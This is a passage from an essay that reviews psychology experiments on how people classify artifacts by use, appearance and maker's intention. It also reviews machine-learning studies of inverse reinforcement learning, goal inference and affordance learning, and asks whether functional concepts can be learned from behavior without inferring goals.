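Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009) used objects of this kind in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*. They told 320 Belgian students about a secluded community in Eastern Europe whose members had adapted some of their belongings to new uses. Each student classified 16 objects, many of which mixed the features of two similar artifacts. For example, an object might look like a scarf and have started out as one, but now serve only as a tie. Some students said whether it was a tie, and others whether it was a scarf.

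The table shows how often students accepted an object as a member of a category, depending on which of its features fitted that category:

| Original function | Appearance | Current function fits | Current function doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | Fits | 95% | 41% |
| Fits | Doesn't fit | 84% | 30% |
| Doesn't fit | Fits | 79% | 11% |
| Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | 59% | 7% |

On average, changing an object's current function moved the figure by about 57 percentage points, changing its original function by about 24, and changing its appearance by about 12. Current function outweighed the other two combined. When an object looked like one thing and had started out as that thing, but people now used it only as another, 59% accepted the new category and 41% the old one.

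Current function had dominated in their earlier studies, so Hampton and colleagues tried to balance it against original function. They said that people used the object for its current function only occasionally, and added that the object really had served its original function.

Most of what guided the students can therefore be observed, such as whether people wear something only with shirts and suits. Even the effect of original function may not come from the maker's intention, because the descriptions combined that intention with how people had used the object in the past. A learner with good records of past and present use could predict most of these answers without information about aims.

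The students also treated artifact categories as overlapping. When only the original function pointed to a different category, 79% accepted the category that fitted the object's current use and appearance, and 30% of those asked about the other category accepted that one. These figures total more than 100%, so some people would presumably have accepted either. Plants and animals with a similar mixture of features more often fell outside both categories. Hampton and colleagues illustrate the overlap with a tower in the French port of Collioure, which began as a lighthouse and became a bell tower. Calling it both would match how people classify artifacts, so that answer would not mean a learner was undecided.

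Hampton and colleagues suggest that Bloom's theory might survive if the villagers who turn a church into an art gallery count as its new designers, so that the most recent intention is what counts. This fits an earlier finding that children no longer called a metal coffee pot a coffee pot once somebody had hammered it into a bird feeder. But this interpretation brings the design criterion much closer to the use criterion. The two criteria would still give different results for uses that nobody decided on, such as when a café's customers gradually start sitting on a plant stand.

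Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004), in *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function*, suggest why use might count for more than history. They propose that people use a causal model to explain what an object does. In this model, the immediate causes are the object's physical structure and what somebody does with it, while its design history and the user's goal are more distant causes. For example, a mop's maker affects how it cleans the floor only through the mop's structure, and the user's wish for a clean floor matters only through how the user moves the mop.

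On this account, people who know an object's structure and see what someone does with it have little need to ask about anyone's intentions. Intentions help when some of that information is missing, because people can use them to guess it. To test the theory, Chaigneau and colleagues wrote scenarios about objects such as a mop and varied these factors separately. Hampton and colleagues report that changing an object's current function always affected what people called it more than changing its intended function did.

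This is the psychological theory most favorable to a learner that can't infer goals, because such a learner can still measure an object's structure and watch what people do with it. Knowing the aim still helps someone who has seen only a little. A person who hears that an unfamiliar brush is for cleaning bottles can guess how to hold it, but a learner that has watched many people clean bottles doesn't need to be told.

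### Names and purposes

What people call an object may not be a good guide to what they think it is. At a picnic, "Pass me that chair" can be a sensible way to ask for a crate. In 2007, Malt and Sloman published four experiments on such effects. According to *More than words* (Bloom, 2007), the experiments show that the context of a conversation affects what people call an artifact, and Malt and Sloman argue that names depend on what speakers are trying to communicate.

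Supporters of the intention theory, which Bloom was defending, can reply that the people at the picnic don't think the crate is really a chair. Malt and Sloman had also asked people what an object *really* was. People then leaned more toward the name that matched its creator's intention, but not in every scenario, and the same features of the conversation that affected naming also affected these answers. Malt and Sloman concluded that intention is an important part of how people think about an object, but not an essence that makes it a member of a kind.

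If names depend on what speakers want to communicate, then speakers' goals help cause what they say, but the learner can still record what they say directly. It can learn that people call a crate a chair at picnics and not in furniture shops, even if it can't tell why they speak at all. Its concept of a chair will then cover different objects on different occasions. That is more complicated than a single list of chairs, but the ambiguity about goals doesn't add to the difficulty.

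Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *From Artifacts to Human Lives*, asked people about objects' purposes instead of their names. Their main example of an artifact is a set of metal tubes that somebody made as drinking straws and people now use as wind chimes. They described such cases to 1,170 participants and varied whether the maker had created the object for a certain use and whether people now used it that way. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that this use was the object's purpose. For artifacts, agreement was 2.48 points higher when the maker had intended the use and 2.33 points higher when people now used the object that way, so the two factors mattered about equally.

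For other things the balance was different, with present practice mattering more for institutions such as a candy company and original design mattering much more for sacred objects. Another study found that the effects also depend on who designs and who uses the thing, which suggests that people treat some parties as authorities over its purpose. A learner would therefore have to find out whose plans and habits count for each kind of object. It could learn this from people's judgments, as it learns anything else about how they speak.

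In some cases, such as when people used a sacred object in a way its maker hadn't intended, most participants either firmly agreed or firmly disagreed that this use was its purpose. Individual participants didn't consistently side with either the maker or the users. Prinzing and colleagues suggest that people may have two ideas of purpose, one for what a thing was originally for and another for what it is for now, and may apply either one at different times. If so, neither criterion is the single correct one, and a learner has to acquire two concepts, only one of which refers to the maker.

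Use would be harder to separate from intention in these results. In the candy company example, the owners decide to concentrate on one kind of lollipop, so "present practice" includes a decision as well as what the company sells. People may have been responding to either.

A second study, with 1,136 people, comes closer to the goal criterion. Every object in it had a use that its maker hadn't intended. On average, participants were about one point more inclined to call this use the object's purpose if the object was good at it. Whether the use was morally good had an extremely small effect. In the morally good version of one example, the candy company's lollipops contained something like vitamin C, and in the bad version they contained something that acted on the body like cocaine.

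Something can be effective without being good for people, since the company in the story can be excellent at selling children an addictive drug. Once a learner knows which use to check, it can often measure effectiveness without assuming anything about what people want. So effectiveness, the factor that mattered more, is also easier to observe. The study doesn't test the goal criterion directly, because it never varied only whether a use served the user's own interests. But if people thought a thing's purpose had to be good for its users, the drugged lollipops would probably have made more difference.

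### What small children learn from a tool

Adults in these experiments read descriptions of what objects were for, but children often have to infer an object's function from the object and from what people do with it.

Kelemen and Carey summarize experiments by Casler and Kelemen, published in 2005 and 2006, in which two-year-olds saw an adult intentionally use a new tool. After a single demonstration, the children treated that use as what the tool was for. They kept returning to the same kind of tool for that task and avoided using it for anything else.

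A single demonstration shows only that the tool can do the job, so the children must have assumed for themselves that it has no other use. Unlike a normative assumption, this one can be tested by further observation. For example, a child who assumes that a spoon is only for eating may later see someone open a tin with one.

Kelemen and Carey conclude that children of this age take an artifact to be "for" one special purpose. A simpler possible explanation is that the children learned to associate an object with a result and formed a habit of keeping one tool for one task, without thinking about what the adult wanted. They would make the same choices in either case, so an experimenter would need cases where an action's result differs from its aim to tell the explanations apart.

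Other experiments show that children can learn a function from the object alone. Earlier studies seemed to contradict this because they repeatedly found that, until the age of six or seven, children applied a new artifact's name to things of the same shape, even if those things did something different. But as Kelemen and Carey point out, many of these studies used odd functions that had little to do with shape, such as absorbing water or letting somebody stick pins in. Much younger children paid attention to function when the objects had more ordinary functions that fit their shape.

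In one experiment, two-year-olds explored a toy called a "gidget", a rectangular object with a hinged flap that slotted into its base like a puzzle piece. The experimenters then asked them to pick another gidget from two objects. The children chose a differently shaped toy with the same kind of flap over a look-alike whose flap slid in like a drawer. Three-year-olds could do this without seeing the objects work, by inferring the function from the structure.

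This is the easiest case for a learner that can't infer goals. The learner needs only the physics of the toy and examples of what people call gidgets, and it doesn't need to watch anyone use one.

The fit between structure and function also seems to affect which functions children accept. In the first of three experiments in *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000), four-year-olds more often extended an object's name to other objects based on function when the function plausibly explained the object's structure. Children who answered slowly also relied more on function. In *Was It Designed To Do That?* (2008), three- and four-year-olds could ask adults about unfamiliar objects. Some saw a function that accounted for the object's structure, while others saw one that was possible but implausible. Those who saw the implausible function were less satisfied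 and kept asking.

These children may have wanted to know what the maker had in mind. A hook makes little sense on a stick meant only for stirring, so whoever added it was probably thinking of another use. Or the children may just have noticed that the explanation left out the hook. They could look for a use that accounts for every part of an object without having any idea that somebody designed it.

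Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues (2006), in *Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape*, tested more directly whether children need to know about design. They found that information about what the creator intended was neither necessary nor sufficient to stop children from relying on shape. Children relied less on shape when given any information that specified the function, including how people currently used the object. This counts against the idea that function matters to children only because they see it as the product of design. If current use is enough, behavior can provide the information just as well as knowledge of the creator's intentions.

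### When children begin to side with the maker

Preschool children do sometimes use the maker's intentions to decide what to call something. In a 1998 experiment by Bloom and Markson, three- and four-year-olds drew a lollipop and a balloon, and later named each drawing according to what they had meant it to be. The two drawings might look exactly alike, so the children couldn't rely on shape to tell them apart. In another study, children from the age of three were more likely to call an object something like "hat" if they heard that somebody had made it on purpose, and to name its material, such as "paint", if they heard that it had come about by accident.

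These are some of the clearest cases in which a person's aim affects what children call a thing. But a drawing has a subject rather than a function like a chair's, and children may believe only that whoever makes a thing gets to name it. Kelemen and Carey distinguish this belief, which other psychologists call "baptism rights", from the full design stance. A child with the design stance also understands that the maker intended the object to do something, and gives that intention more weight than how somebody uses the object now.

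Researchers disagree about when this understanding appears, and Kelemen and Carey's own experiments gave different results. In Matan and Carey's 2001 experiments, participants heard stories in which one character made an object for a purpose, such as eating dinner from it, but another character threw it around a park as a toy before anyone had used it as intended. The experimenters then asked whether it was a plate or a frisbee. Four-year-olds chose the maker's category no more often than chance in one study and only slightly more often in another. Many also had trouble remembering who had made the object and why. Six-year-olds answered like adults and explained their answers by what the maker had wanted.

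Kelemen had found signs of the design stance earlier. In a 1999 experiment, four- and five-year-olds heard about objects designed for one job, such as squeezing lemons, and then used by somebody else for another, such as picking up snails. The children tended to say that the object was for what its designer had intended, whether the later use was accidental or intentional and whether it happened once or many times. Overall, they didn't differ from adults. A later study with real objects found the same tendency in four- and five-year-olds, and the five-year-olds chose the designer's function 72% of the time. Three-year-olds chose at random.

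German and Johnson used a similar method in 2002 but didn't get this result. Their five-year-olds accepted the designer's name for an object over somebody else's, but when asked what the object was "really for", they didn't reliably prefer the designer's purpose to the current user's. Kelemen and Carey suspect that the materials were at fault, because even the adults had trouble. At first, more than half of the adults sided with the designer on at most half of the trials. Problems with the materials may explain the children's answers, but they also weaken the evidence about adults, since Kelemen and Carey cite the same study as evidence that adults give priority to design.

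Problem-solving experiments seemed to support the later age. German and Defeyter gave children problems such as how to reach a shelf using a box. Six- and seven-year-olds found it hard to ignore that the box was a container, while five-year-olds more readily saw it as something to stand on. German and Defeyter took this to mean that the younger children didn't yet think of the box as having a fixed function. But Kelemen found no correlation between how strongly children got stuck in this way and how much weight they gave to design. In a related task, Defeyter asked children to list uses for familiar objects such as a brick. Five-year-olds suggested more unusual uses than seven-year-olds, but the difference disappeared when the instructions made clear that unusual answers were welcome. The older children may just have been more concerned with giving conventional answers.

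Researchers also disagree about how hard it is to think about design. German and Johnson argue that a child has to represent one intention inside another, because the maker intends that the user will intend to do something with the object. Kelemen and Carey reply that it may be enough to think that the maker intends the object to do something. If so, a machine would have fewer mental states to infer, but it would still have to infer the maker's aim.

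A 2006 study by DiYanni and Kelemen separates design from usefulness most clearly. Children had to choose between a pestle and an obviously unsuitable fluffy object for crushing cookies. The experimenter could lead three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, to choose the fluffy object, and only by misleadingly telling them that it was "made for" crushing cookies.

Nothing about the fluffy object's structure or performance supports this function, so here the children relied on a claim about what somebody intended. They may have been deferring to a confident adult, but deference alone doesn't explain why the two-year-olds resisted. Like the nazar, the object has a purpose only because somebody supposedly intended it to have one. However, the experiment tested which tool children would pick up, not what they would call it.

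### Whether a learner has to infer an aim

People infer aims when they learn what things are for. Kelemen and Carey trace this ability to an innate system that infants use to interpret certain patterns of motion, such as one thing moving in response to another, as the behavior of an agent with a goal. Adults similarly see goals in the movements of simple shapes. If Kelemen and Carey are right, evolution may have supplied some of the normative assumptions that people share.

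These experiments don't show that people have to infer aims to learn functions. The two-year-olds who sorted gidgets could have succeeded by attending only to how the flap worked, and the children in Truxaw and colleagues' study didn't need to hear about the maker. Both groups may still have thought about somebody's aims. An experiment can show that people use a piece of information, but to show that they need it, the experiment has to rule out other available information that would lead to the same answer.

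Psychologists also use "goal" in a weaker sense than the theory of inverse reinforcement learning does. Suppose a child watches a woman ring a bell with an unfamiliar tool and concludes that she is trying to ring it. This may mean only that her behavior is organized around ringing the bell, so that she would pick up the tool again if she dropped it, reach around obstacles, and stop once the bell rang. These responses are part of her policy, so they are the same under every compatible pair. The child may also assume that she wants the bell to ring. Her behavior doesn't establish this, but the tool is for ringing bells whether or not she wants that.

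A learner could therefore work out an object's function by identifying the result people use it to achieve. A record of what happened isn't enough for this, because the answer also depends on what people would do if things went differently. A few observations may not be enough to identify the result, and an infant's readiness to see goals is probably a very good way to guess. But later behavior would reveal a wrong guess. If the woman kept shaking the tool after the bell had rung, the child could conclude that she was using it for something else.

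The judgments about makers are harder to reproduce in this way. But in most of these experiments, the experimenter told participants the maker's aim, so they didn't have to infer it. Their answers show how people classify an object once they believe that somebody made it for tea, not how they would find out what it was made for. A machine can learn the same pattern by observing that people who hear "It was made for tea" tend to call the object a teapot. Both the sentence and the answer are behavior, and the machine can connect them without deciding whether the maker was sincere.

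Outside the laboratory, people infer what a maker intended from an object's shape, its construction, and what its maker and seller say about it. A machine can use the same evidence to predict what people will call the object, and its prediction could be right even if people are wrong about the maker's intention. Suppose a potter designs a watering can, finds that teapots sell better, and tells everybody that it was a teapot from the start. People and the machine will both call it a teapot. They are right if "teapot" means something that people call a teapot after hearing its history, but wrong if it means something that its maker intended for tea. In the second case, they would need to know what the potter actually intended to discover their mistake.

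## Experiments with machines that learn from human behavior

Researchers have built some machines that infer what people want from their behavior, and others that learn where people hold objects, how they move them and what they call them, without representing anybody's goals. If the ambiguity about goals does not extend to functional concepts, the second kind should be able to learn those concepts without the assumptions about planning that the first kind needs.

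### Learning rewards and errors together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer people's rewards while also learning how they plan. They simulated the people, which let them check the inferred rewards against the true ones. Each simulated person moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One person planned perfectly. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one gave in to nearby rewards, one took long detours to avoid temptation, one was overconfident that it would move where it meant to, and one was underconfident. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve.

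The machine represented a planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It could adjust the network, the rewards or both to bring this policy closer to the person's. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that adjusting both cannot identify the person's rewards without a further assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the machine was given 7,000 grids with known rewards, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, it was given no rewards. Its network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner, and then the machine adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both remedies assume that a person plans the same way on every grid.

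Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning a route with the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward the route collected. They also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the person's next actions.

| What the machine assumes about the planner | Reward collected, average for all twelve people | Actions predicted, faultless person |
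|---|---|---|
| It is faultless | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| It is noisy but otherwise faultless | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Nothing, but some rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| It is close to faultless | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Nothing, and no rewards are known | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The machine in the last row predicted behavior best, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. Choosing among the five by predictive accuracy would therefore select the machine that is worst at inferring what people want.

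The reward score depends mostly on whether the machine has identified the best square in each grid. As Shah and colleagues suggest, a machine that has identified only that square can go there and stay, and it will score nearly as well as possible. The machine in the last row failed to do even this, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coarse information about goals can be recovered without further assumptions. The machine in the row above differed only in starting from a planner that pursues rewards competently. The experiment doesn't show whether a weaker assumption, such as that people seek rewards more often than they avoid them, would have been enough.

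Some of the errors in the table come from the neural network, which only approximates a planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed faultless planning, the machine collected 98% of the possible reward after watching the faultless person. It collected at least 96% after watching each of four of the five people with a systematic bias and no added noise, but only 87.5% after watching the fifth, who was short-sighted. This is probably because the other four usually still reach the best square, while the short-sighted person settles on a nearby one, which the machine then mistakes for the square that would serve them best.

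### What a wrong model of error does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They explain that checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one, which an experimenter doesn't know for real people. Asking people for it doesn't solve this, because the experimenter then has to assume which errors affect their answers.

In Chan and colleagues' main experiment, each environment had ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They changed one part of a simulated person's planning at a time, such as by making the person optimistic or unable to look far ahead. They then compared a machine that knew about the bias with one that made the usual assumption of random noise. Both calculated exactly how likely each reward function was, given the person's behavior. The second machine sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior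 and kept its initial guesses.

In one example, a grid has a small reward near the bottom and another farther away at the top. A short-sighted person heads for the bottom because they don't see the top. A machine that assumes human errors are random infers that the top reward can't be much larger, since otherwise the person would have gone there.

The machine didn't need a perfect model of the person's bias. In many cases, it did much better when given the kind of bias but not its strength than when it treated the bias as noise. It did better even when its model had the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

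Chan and colleagues also found that errors can make people's goals easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who looked seven steps ahead behaved similarly whatever their rewards were, so watching them removed almost none of the machine's uncertainty about those rewards. Drivers who looked only three steps ahead tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged, which removed about half of the uncertainty. The machine could learn from this difference only because it knew how far ahead the drivers looked, and the same behavior would mislead a machine with the wrong model of the driver.

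### Choosing from a short list of goals

A machine may not need a whole reward function if it only has to work out which of a few goals someone has. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, gave a machine lists of three to twenty possible goals. In one game, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one locked door. The method assumes that the agent plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that plan, and then plans again.

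This lets the machine recognize a goal that the agent never reaches. In one case, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem and gets stuck at the second. The machine still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. When eight people watched ten routes through the maze, their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the machine's and 0.51 with those of a machine that treated errors as random noise.

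Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the machine on routes from five real people. Three-quarters of the way through each route, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, compared with 33% for guessing. In a game where the player spells one of five words with blocks, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A comparison with the noise assumption suggests that the realistic model of planning does not explain these results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave one version of the noise-based machine advance access to the routes so that it could do its calculations in reasonable time. A quarter of the way through simulated routes, their own method ranked the right goal first more often in three of the four games. Three-quarters of the way through, the noise-based machine was ahead in all four, even though the faulty routes came from the kind of planner that their method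 assumes. It ranked the right goal first 80% of the time against 74% in the maze, and 100% against 87% in the game with twenty goals.

So a realistic planner helps a machine guess the goal early in a route, but late in the route a machine with a cruder planner can do as well or better. Both machines rely on the short list and on the assumption that agents head toward what they want. The list for the maze has no entry for an agent that wants to stay away from the blue gem and always does the opposite of what would please it. Leaving that entry out is a sensible normative assumption, but the machine didn't learn it from the routes.

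None of these experiments used the same behavior to compare a machine that chose among a few goals with one that inferred a full reward function, so they don't directly show which task can be done more reliably. They do suggest that a machine can identify a coarse goal from behavior if somebody has already ruled out explanations that reverse or ignore that goal. Without that step, the machine can fail to identify the goal, as Shah and colleagues' last machine did.

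### Newer lists, longer videos

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, a 2025 paper, uses a language model to propose the possible goals and actions instead of fixing the list in advance. A planning model then calculates how well each goal explains what the person did. The combination improved the social reasoning of small language models in particular. But the list is still limited to goals that somebody would think of suggesting, because a language model learns from what people write, and people seldom write about unusual goals such as wanting to be pricked by a cactus.

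*EgoToM* (2025) tests how well models and people can infer goals from first-person videos of everyday activities by having them choose among three answers. Most models identified the camera wearer's goal more than 80% of the time when they had enough context, and people did so almost 90% of the time. Both did worse at inferring the camera wearer's beliefs or next actions. This difference matters for functional concepts because an observer needs to know a man's beliefs to tell whether he wants anchovies or has mistaken the can for tuna.

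Here too, models do better when they can choose from a list of answers. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), people chose the right goal 97% of the time when the options were very different and 93% of the time when they were similar. The best model scored 91% and 84%. But *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that when models had to name a goal without any options, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but matching the accounts people give of one another's goals would still not rule out every other account.

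### What has followed Shah and colleagues

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) build directly on Shah and colleagues' use of known rewards. They trained a neural network to predict true rewards from behavior, using many paired examples and no model of planning. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered nearly all the possible reward from every kind of biased person.

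The method was also tested on a simulated robot arm. In some demonstrations, the arm gestured toward the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still scored 0.82, where 1 means the object has reached its goal and 0 means it is no closer than at the start. Training on the true rewards gave 0.90, while methods that imitate the demonstration scored 0 or less. In other demonstrations, the arm systematically reached for the wrong place, even as far off as the mirror image of the right one. The network could learn to undo these errors by using the known rewards to work out how the arm's movements related to the right place.

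This is the clearest evidence that a machine can understand somebody who systematically does the wrong thing. It also shows that the machine needs information about rewards, which Schwarzer and colleagues took from the simulator. They describe estimating rewards from other signals as an open problem. With real people, somebody would have to supply the rewards for the training examples, and that person would face the same choice among compatible pairs.

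*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that doesn't commit to one model of error. A researcher specifies how far from optimal the person's behavior may be, and the machine keeps every reward function under which the behavior falls within that limit. As with the forager's mushrooms, limiting the size of the errors can be enough to settle the clear cases. The limit is a normative assumption, but it is at least explicit.

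A third approach is to look for particular mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use people's actions to estimate what they pay attention to, and test the method on simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic. A method like this might reveal that the visitor overlooks cracks. But if a driver passes too close to a cyclist, we can conclude that the driver overlooked the cyclist only by assuming that the driver would have minded passing so close.

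### Real people crossing a road

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues inferred rewards from the behavior of 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method assumes that people look only some steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation, whereas a standard method assumes that people consider the whole future.

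On routes the machine hadn't seen, the newer method's top prediction matched the person's action 65% of the time for pedestrians and 72% for drivers, up from 55% and 63%. But a machine that copied people without using a reward function did better, at 69% and 79%. So dividing behavior into a planner and a reward function didn't give the best predictions of these people's actions.

Changing the planner altered the inferred rewards only a little more than rerunning the same method did. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Repeated runs of the same method gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers.

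Some coarse features were even more stable. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian task into ten kinds of situation, based on the person's position and how close the cars were. Under both methods, stepping forward had a higher immediate reward than standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often in six of them, presumably to wait for cars to pass.

This gives some support to the view that reasonable accounts of behavior agree about coarse goals, but the two methods are similar. Both assume that people try to obtain reward and differ mainly in how far ahead they look, so neither would infer that the pedestrians wanted to be run over. Their agreement doesn't show that either is right, since nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

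### Learning how people use things

Robotics researchers call the ways someone can use an object its *affordances*. *VAGNet* (2026) introduces a system that learns which parts of an object support each use by processing videos of people using objects. Its dataset pairs nearly 4,000 videos with 37,000 three-dimensional scans of objects, covering 38 object categories and 22 kinds of affordance. *VideoAfford* (2026) does something similar with a language model that can also process video. *RoboPCA* (2026) predicts where a robot should touch an object and in what position, and *VLAff* (2026) learns from first-person videos where to make contact, how to grip and what path to follow.

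The system in *AFUN* (2026) combines several of these abilities. Given an image with depth information and a written task, it marks the part of the object to touch and draws the movement that should follow. It marked the right parts more accurately than every competing system on eight test sets, and it could control a real robot without further training for that robot.

These systems predict contacts and movements, which does not require inferring whether the people in the videos enjoyed what they were doing, planned it well or would have been better off doing something else. A system shown video of the visitor to the garden could learn that people lower themselves onto the flat part of a chair, which is true under every account of what she wants.

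Other tests examine what models know about an object's purpose. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), a model watches a video of a place and answers questions such as which television a remote control belongs to. It may have to find the manual to explain how to operate a particular device. In *EgoTools* (2026), models answer 1,000 questions about how people use tools in first-person videos, and researchers compare the models' performance with that of five people who answered every question and could replay the videos freely.

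*PAC Bench* (2025) tested whether models could name the affordances of 115 classes of object. The models varied widely in how often they named at least one correctly, and almost all scored close to zero at naming the complete set. The second measure is strict, because one omission counts as a failure and it isn't obvious where the list should end. A chair is for sitting on, but people also stand on it, hang coats on it and wedge it under door handles. A learner can recognize chairs without knowing the whole list, though it may need to know more of it to tell a standard use from an improvised one.

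### Labels are behavior too

These successes are easy to overinterpret because people told the machines much of what they had to learn. The scans in VAGNet's dataset are marked to show where each affordance is. AFUN learns from descriptions, marked regions and recorded movements. A machine that uses a manual gets an explicit statement of what the device is for. A machine that has seen thousands of objects labeled "chair" has received part of the concept's extension directly, and it then has to generalize to new cases.

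Human labels are a legitimate aid in testing whether goals make functional concepts unlearnable. Labeling an object is part of people's policy, so it stays the same under every compatible pair. After people mark the seat of one chair, the machine only has to predict how such people would mark the next, without assuming that they were rational or cared about the job.

This help limits what the experiments show about learning from use alone. A stricter test would check whether a machine given unlabeled videos sorts objects as people do. *VideoAfford* mentions the potential of unlabeled videos as a subject for future work.

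Labels can also depend on judgments about what is beneficial. If gardeners label photographs of plants as weeds, a machine trained on those labels can learn to use the word as they do, including for plants they wrongly think are harmful. If "weed" means a plant the gardeners would be better off without, the machine has learned their mistake, and testing it against their labels won't reveal this.

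### What a room can't tell a robot

Freestone argues in *Semantics in robotics* that robots cannot work out what objects are for by examining them, although some researchers hope they will do so without such help. The main example is an ornamental mug. It looks like any other mug and would hold coffee, but the household doesn't drink from it. No measurement of the mug will reveal this, because it depends on what these people have habitually done.

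The argument is that what counts as the proper use of an object is a *convention*, a regularity in people's behavior that could have been different, like driving on the left. Since more than one convention is compatible with the same physical surroundings, a robot can't tell from the surroundings alone which one people follow. It has to watch people on several occasions, or somebody has to tell it.

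In response to the objection that people seem to infer what objects are for all the time, Freestone argues that they are remembering. On this account, people see at once what everything in a strange kitchen is for because they have seen many kitchens before and project what they learned there onto the new one. They do this so quickly that the purposes seem to be in the objects. People without this background struggle too. An archaeologist who finds an unfamiliar object with nothing around it can hardly guess what it was for, or whether it was purely an ornament.

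A better objection is that rooms contain physical traces of what people did in them. The ornamental mug may be dusty and stand on a high shelf, while the others have coffee stains. But a robot can interpret these traces as evidence of use only if it already knows something about people, such as that they wash what they drink from and display what they admire. The objection therefore shows that a robot can learn a particular household's habits without watching that household, but not that it could do so without ever having learned about human habits.

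Physical structure can also narrow the possibilities more than the mug example suggests. The two-year-olds who sorted gidgets by their flaps could see how a flap worked without knowing any convention. Freestone accepts that a robot could use physics to rule out some uses, and that an advanced robot could discover that a fork can comb hair. But it couldn't learn from the fork alone that forks are *for* eating, since nothing in the fork favors that use over the others it permits.

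Freestone therefore recommends that engineers attempt the "ethnographer's challenge," which is to learn how a community uses objects by living among its members. Two harder challenges are identifying an unknown object's use with no context, as an archaeologist might want to, and inventing new uses for any combination of objects. Freestone thinks a machine that could invent such uses on sight would be a superintelligence, far more capable than it needs to be to handle cutlery.

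Freestone treats an object's affordances as the uses that the relevant people actually make of it, which is close to the use criterion. This makes the argument encouraging for a learner that can watch people, because it can learn conventions of use from regularities in what they do, without access to their intentions. A robot can learn that nobody drinks from the mug without knowing whether the family treasures it or has forgotten it is there. The robot will still have to distinguish an object's name from its use, because people call the ornament a mug even though it isn't for drinking from in that house.

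### Things that are broken or do no good

In these experiments, people use most objects as their makers intended, and that use benefits them. A machine that confused actual use, intended use and benefit to the user would therefore still score well. To detect this confusion, researchers would have to test machines on objects that are broken, misused or useless.

The closest example found in a limited search is *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage* (2026). In one of its tests, a model sees a picture of a fire-damaged object and has to state its original function or primary use in five words or fewer, without being told what kind of object it is. The answers fall into twenty categories, such as seating, lighting and food storage. When the damage was severe, models sometimes gave vague answers such as "container" or "furniture", which could still earn partial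 credit.

A model that answers "seating" for a burnt chair gives the same answer as the design criterion, even though nobody would sit there now. The answer is correct, but the model may only have recognized a chair and recalled what chairs are for. The test doesn't require it to judge whether the object still works, and the objects were presumably used as their makers intended.

The search found no test of machines on categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to stand on when changing a light bulb. It didn't cover misused objects or ineffective ones like the nazar, so tests of machines on those may exist.

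A test of this kind could use sound chairs and chairs with a crack that the sitters can't see. After watching people sit on both, a machine would have to identify which chairs people sit on and which are good for them to sit on. The experimenter can check the first answer by counting sitters, but needs to know what the sitters want to check the second. In a simulation, the experimenter can decide this in advance, as Shah and colleagues did. With real people, the experimenter would first have to decide which of them had made a mistake.
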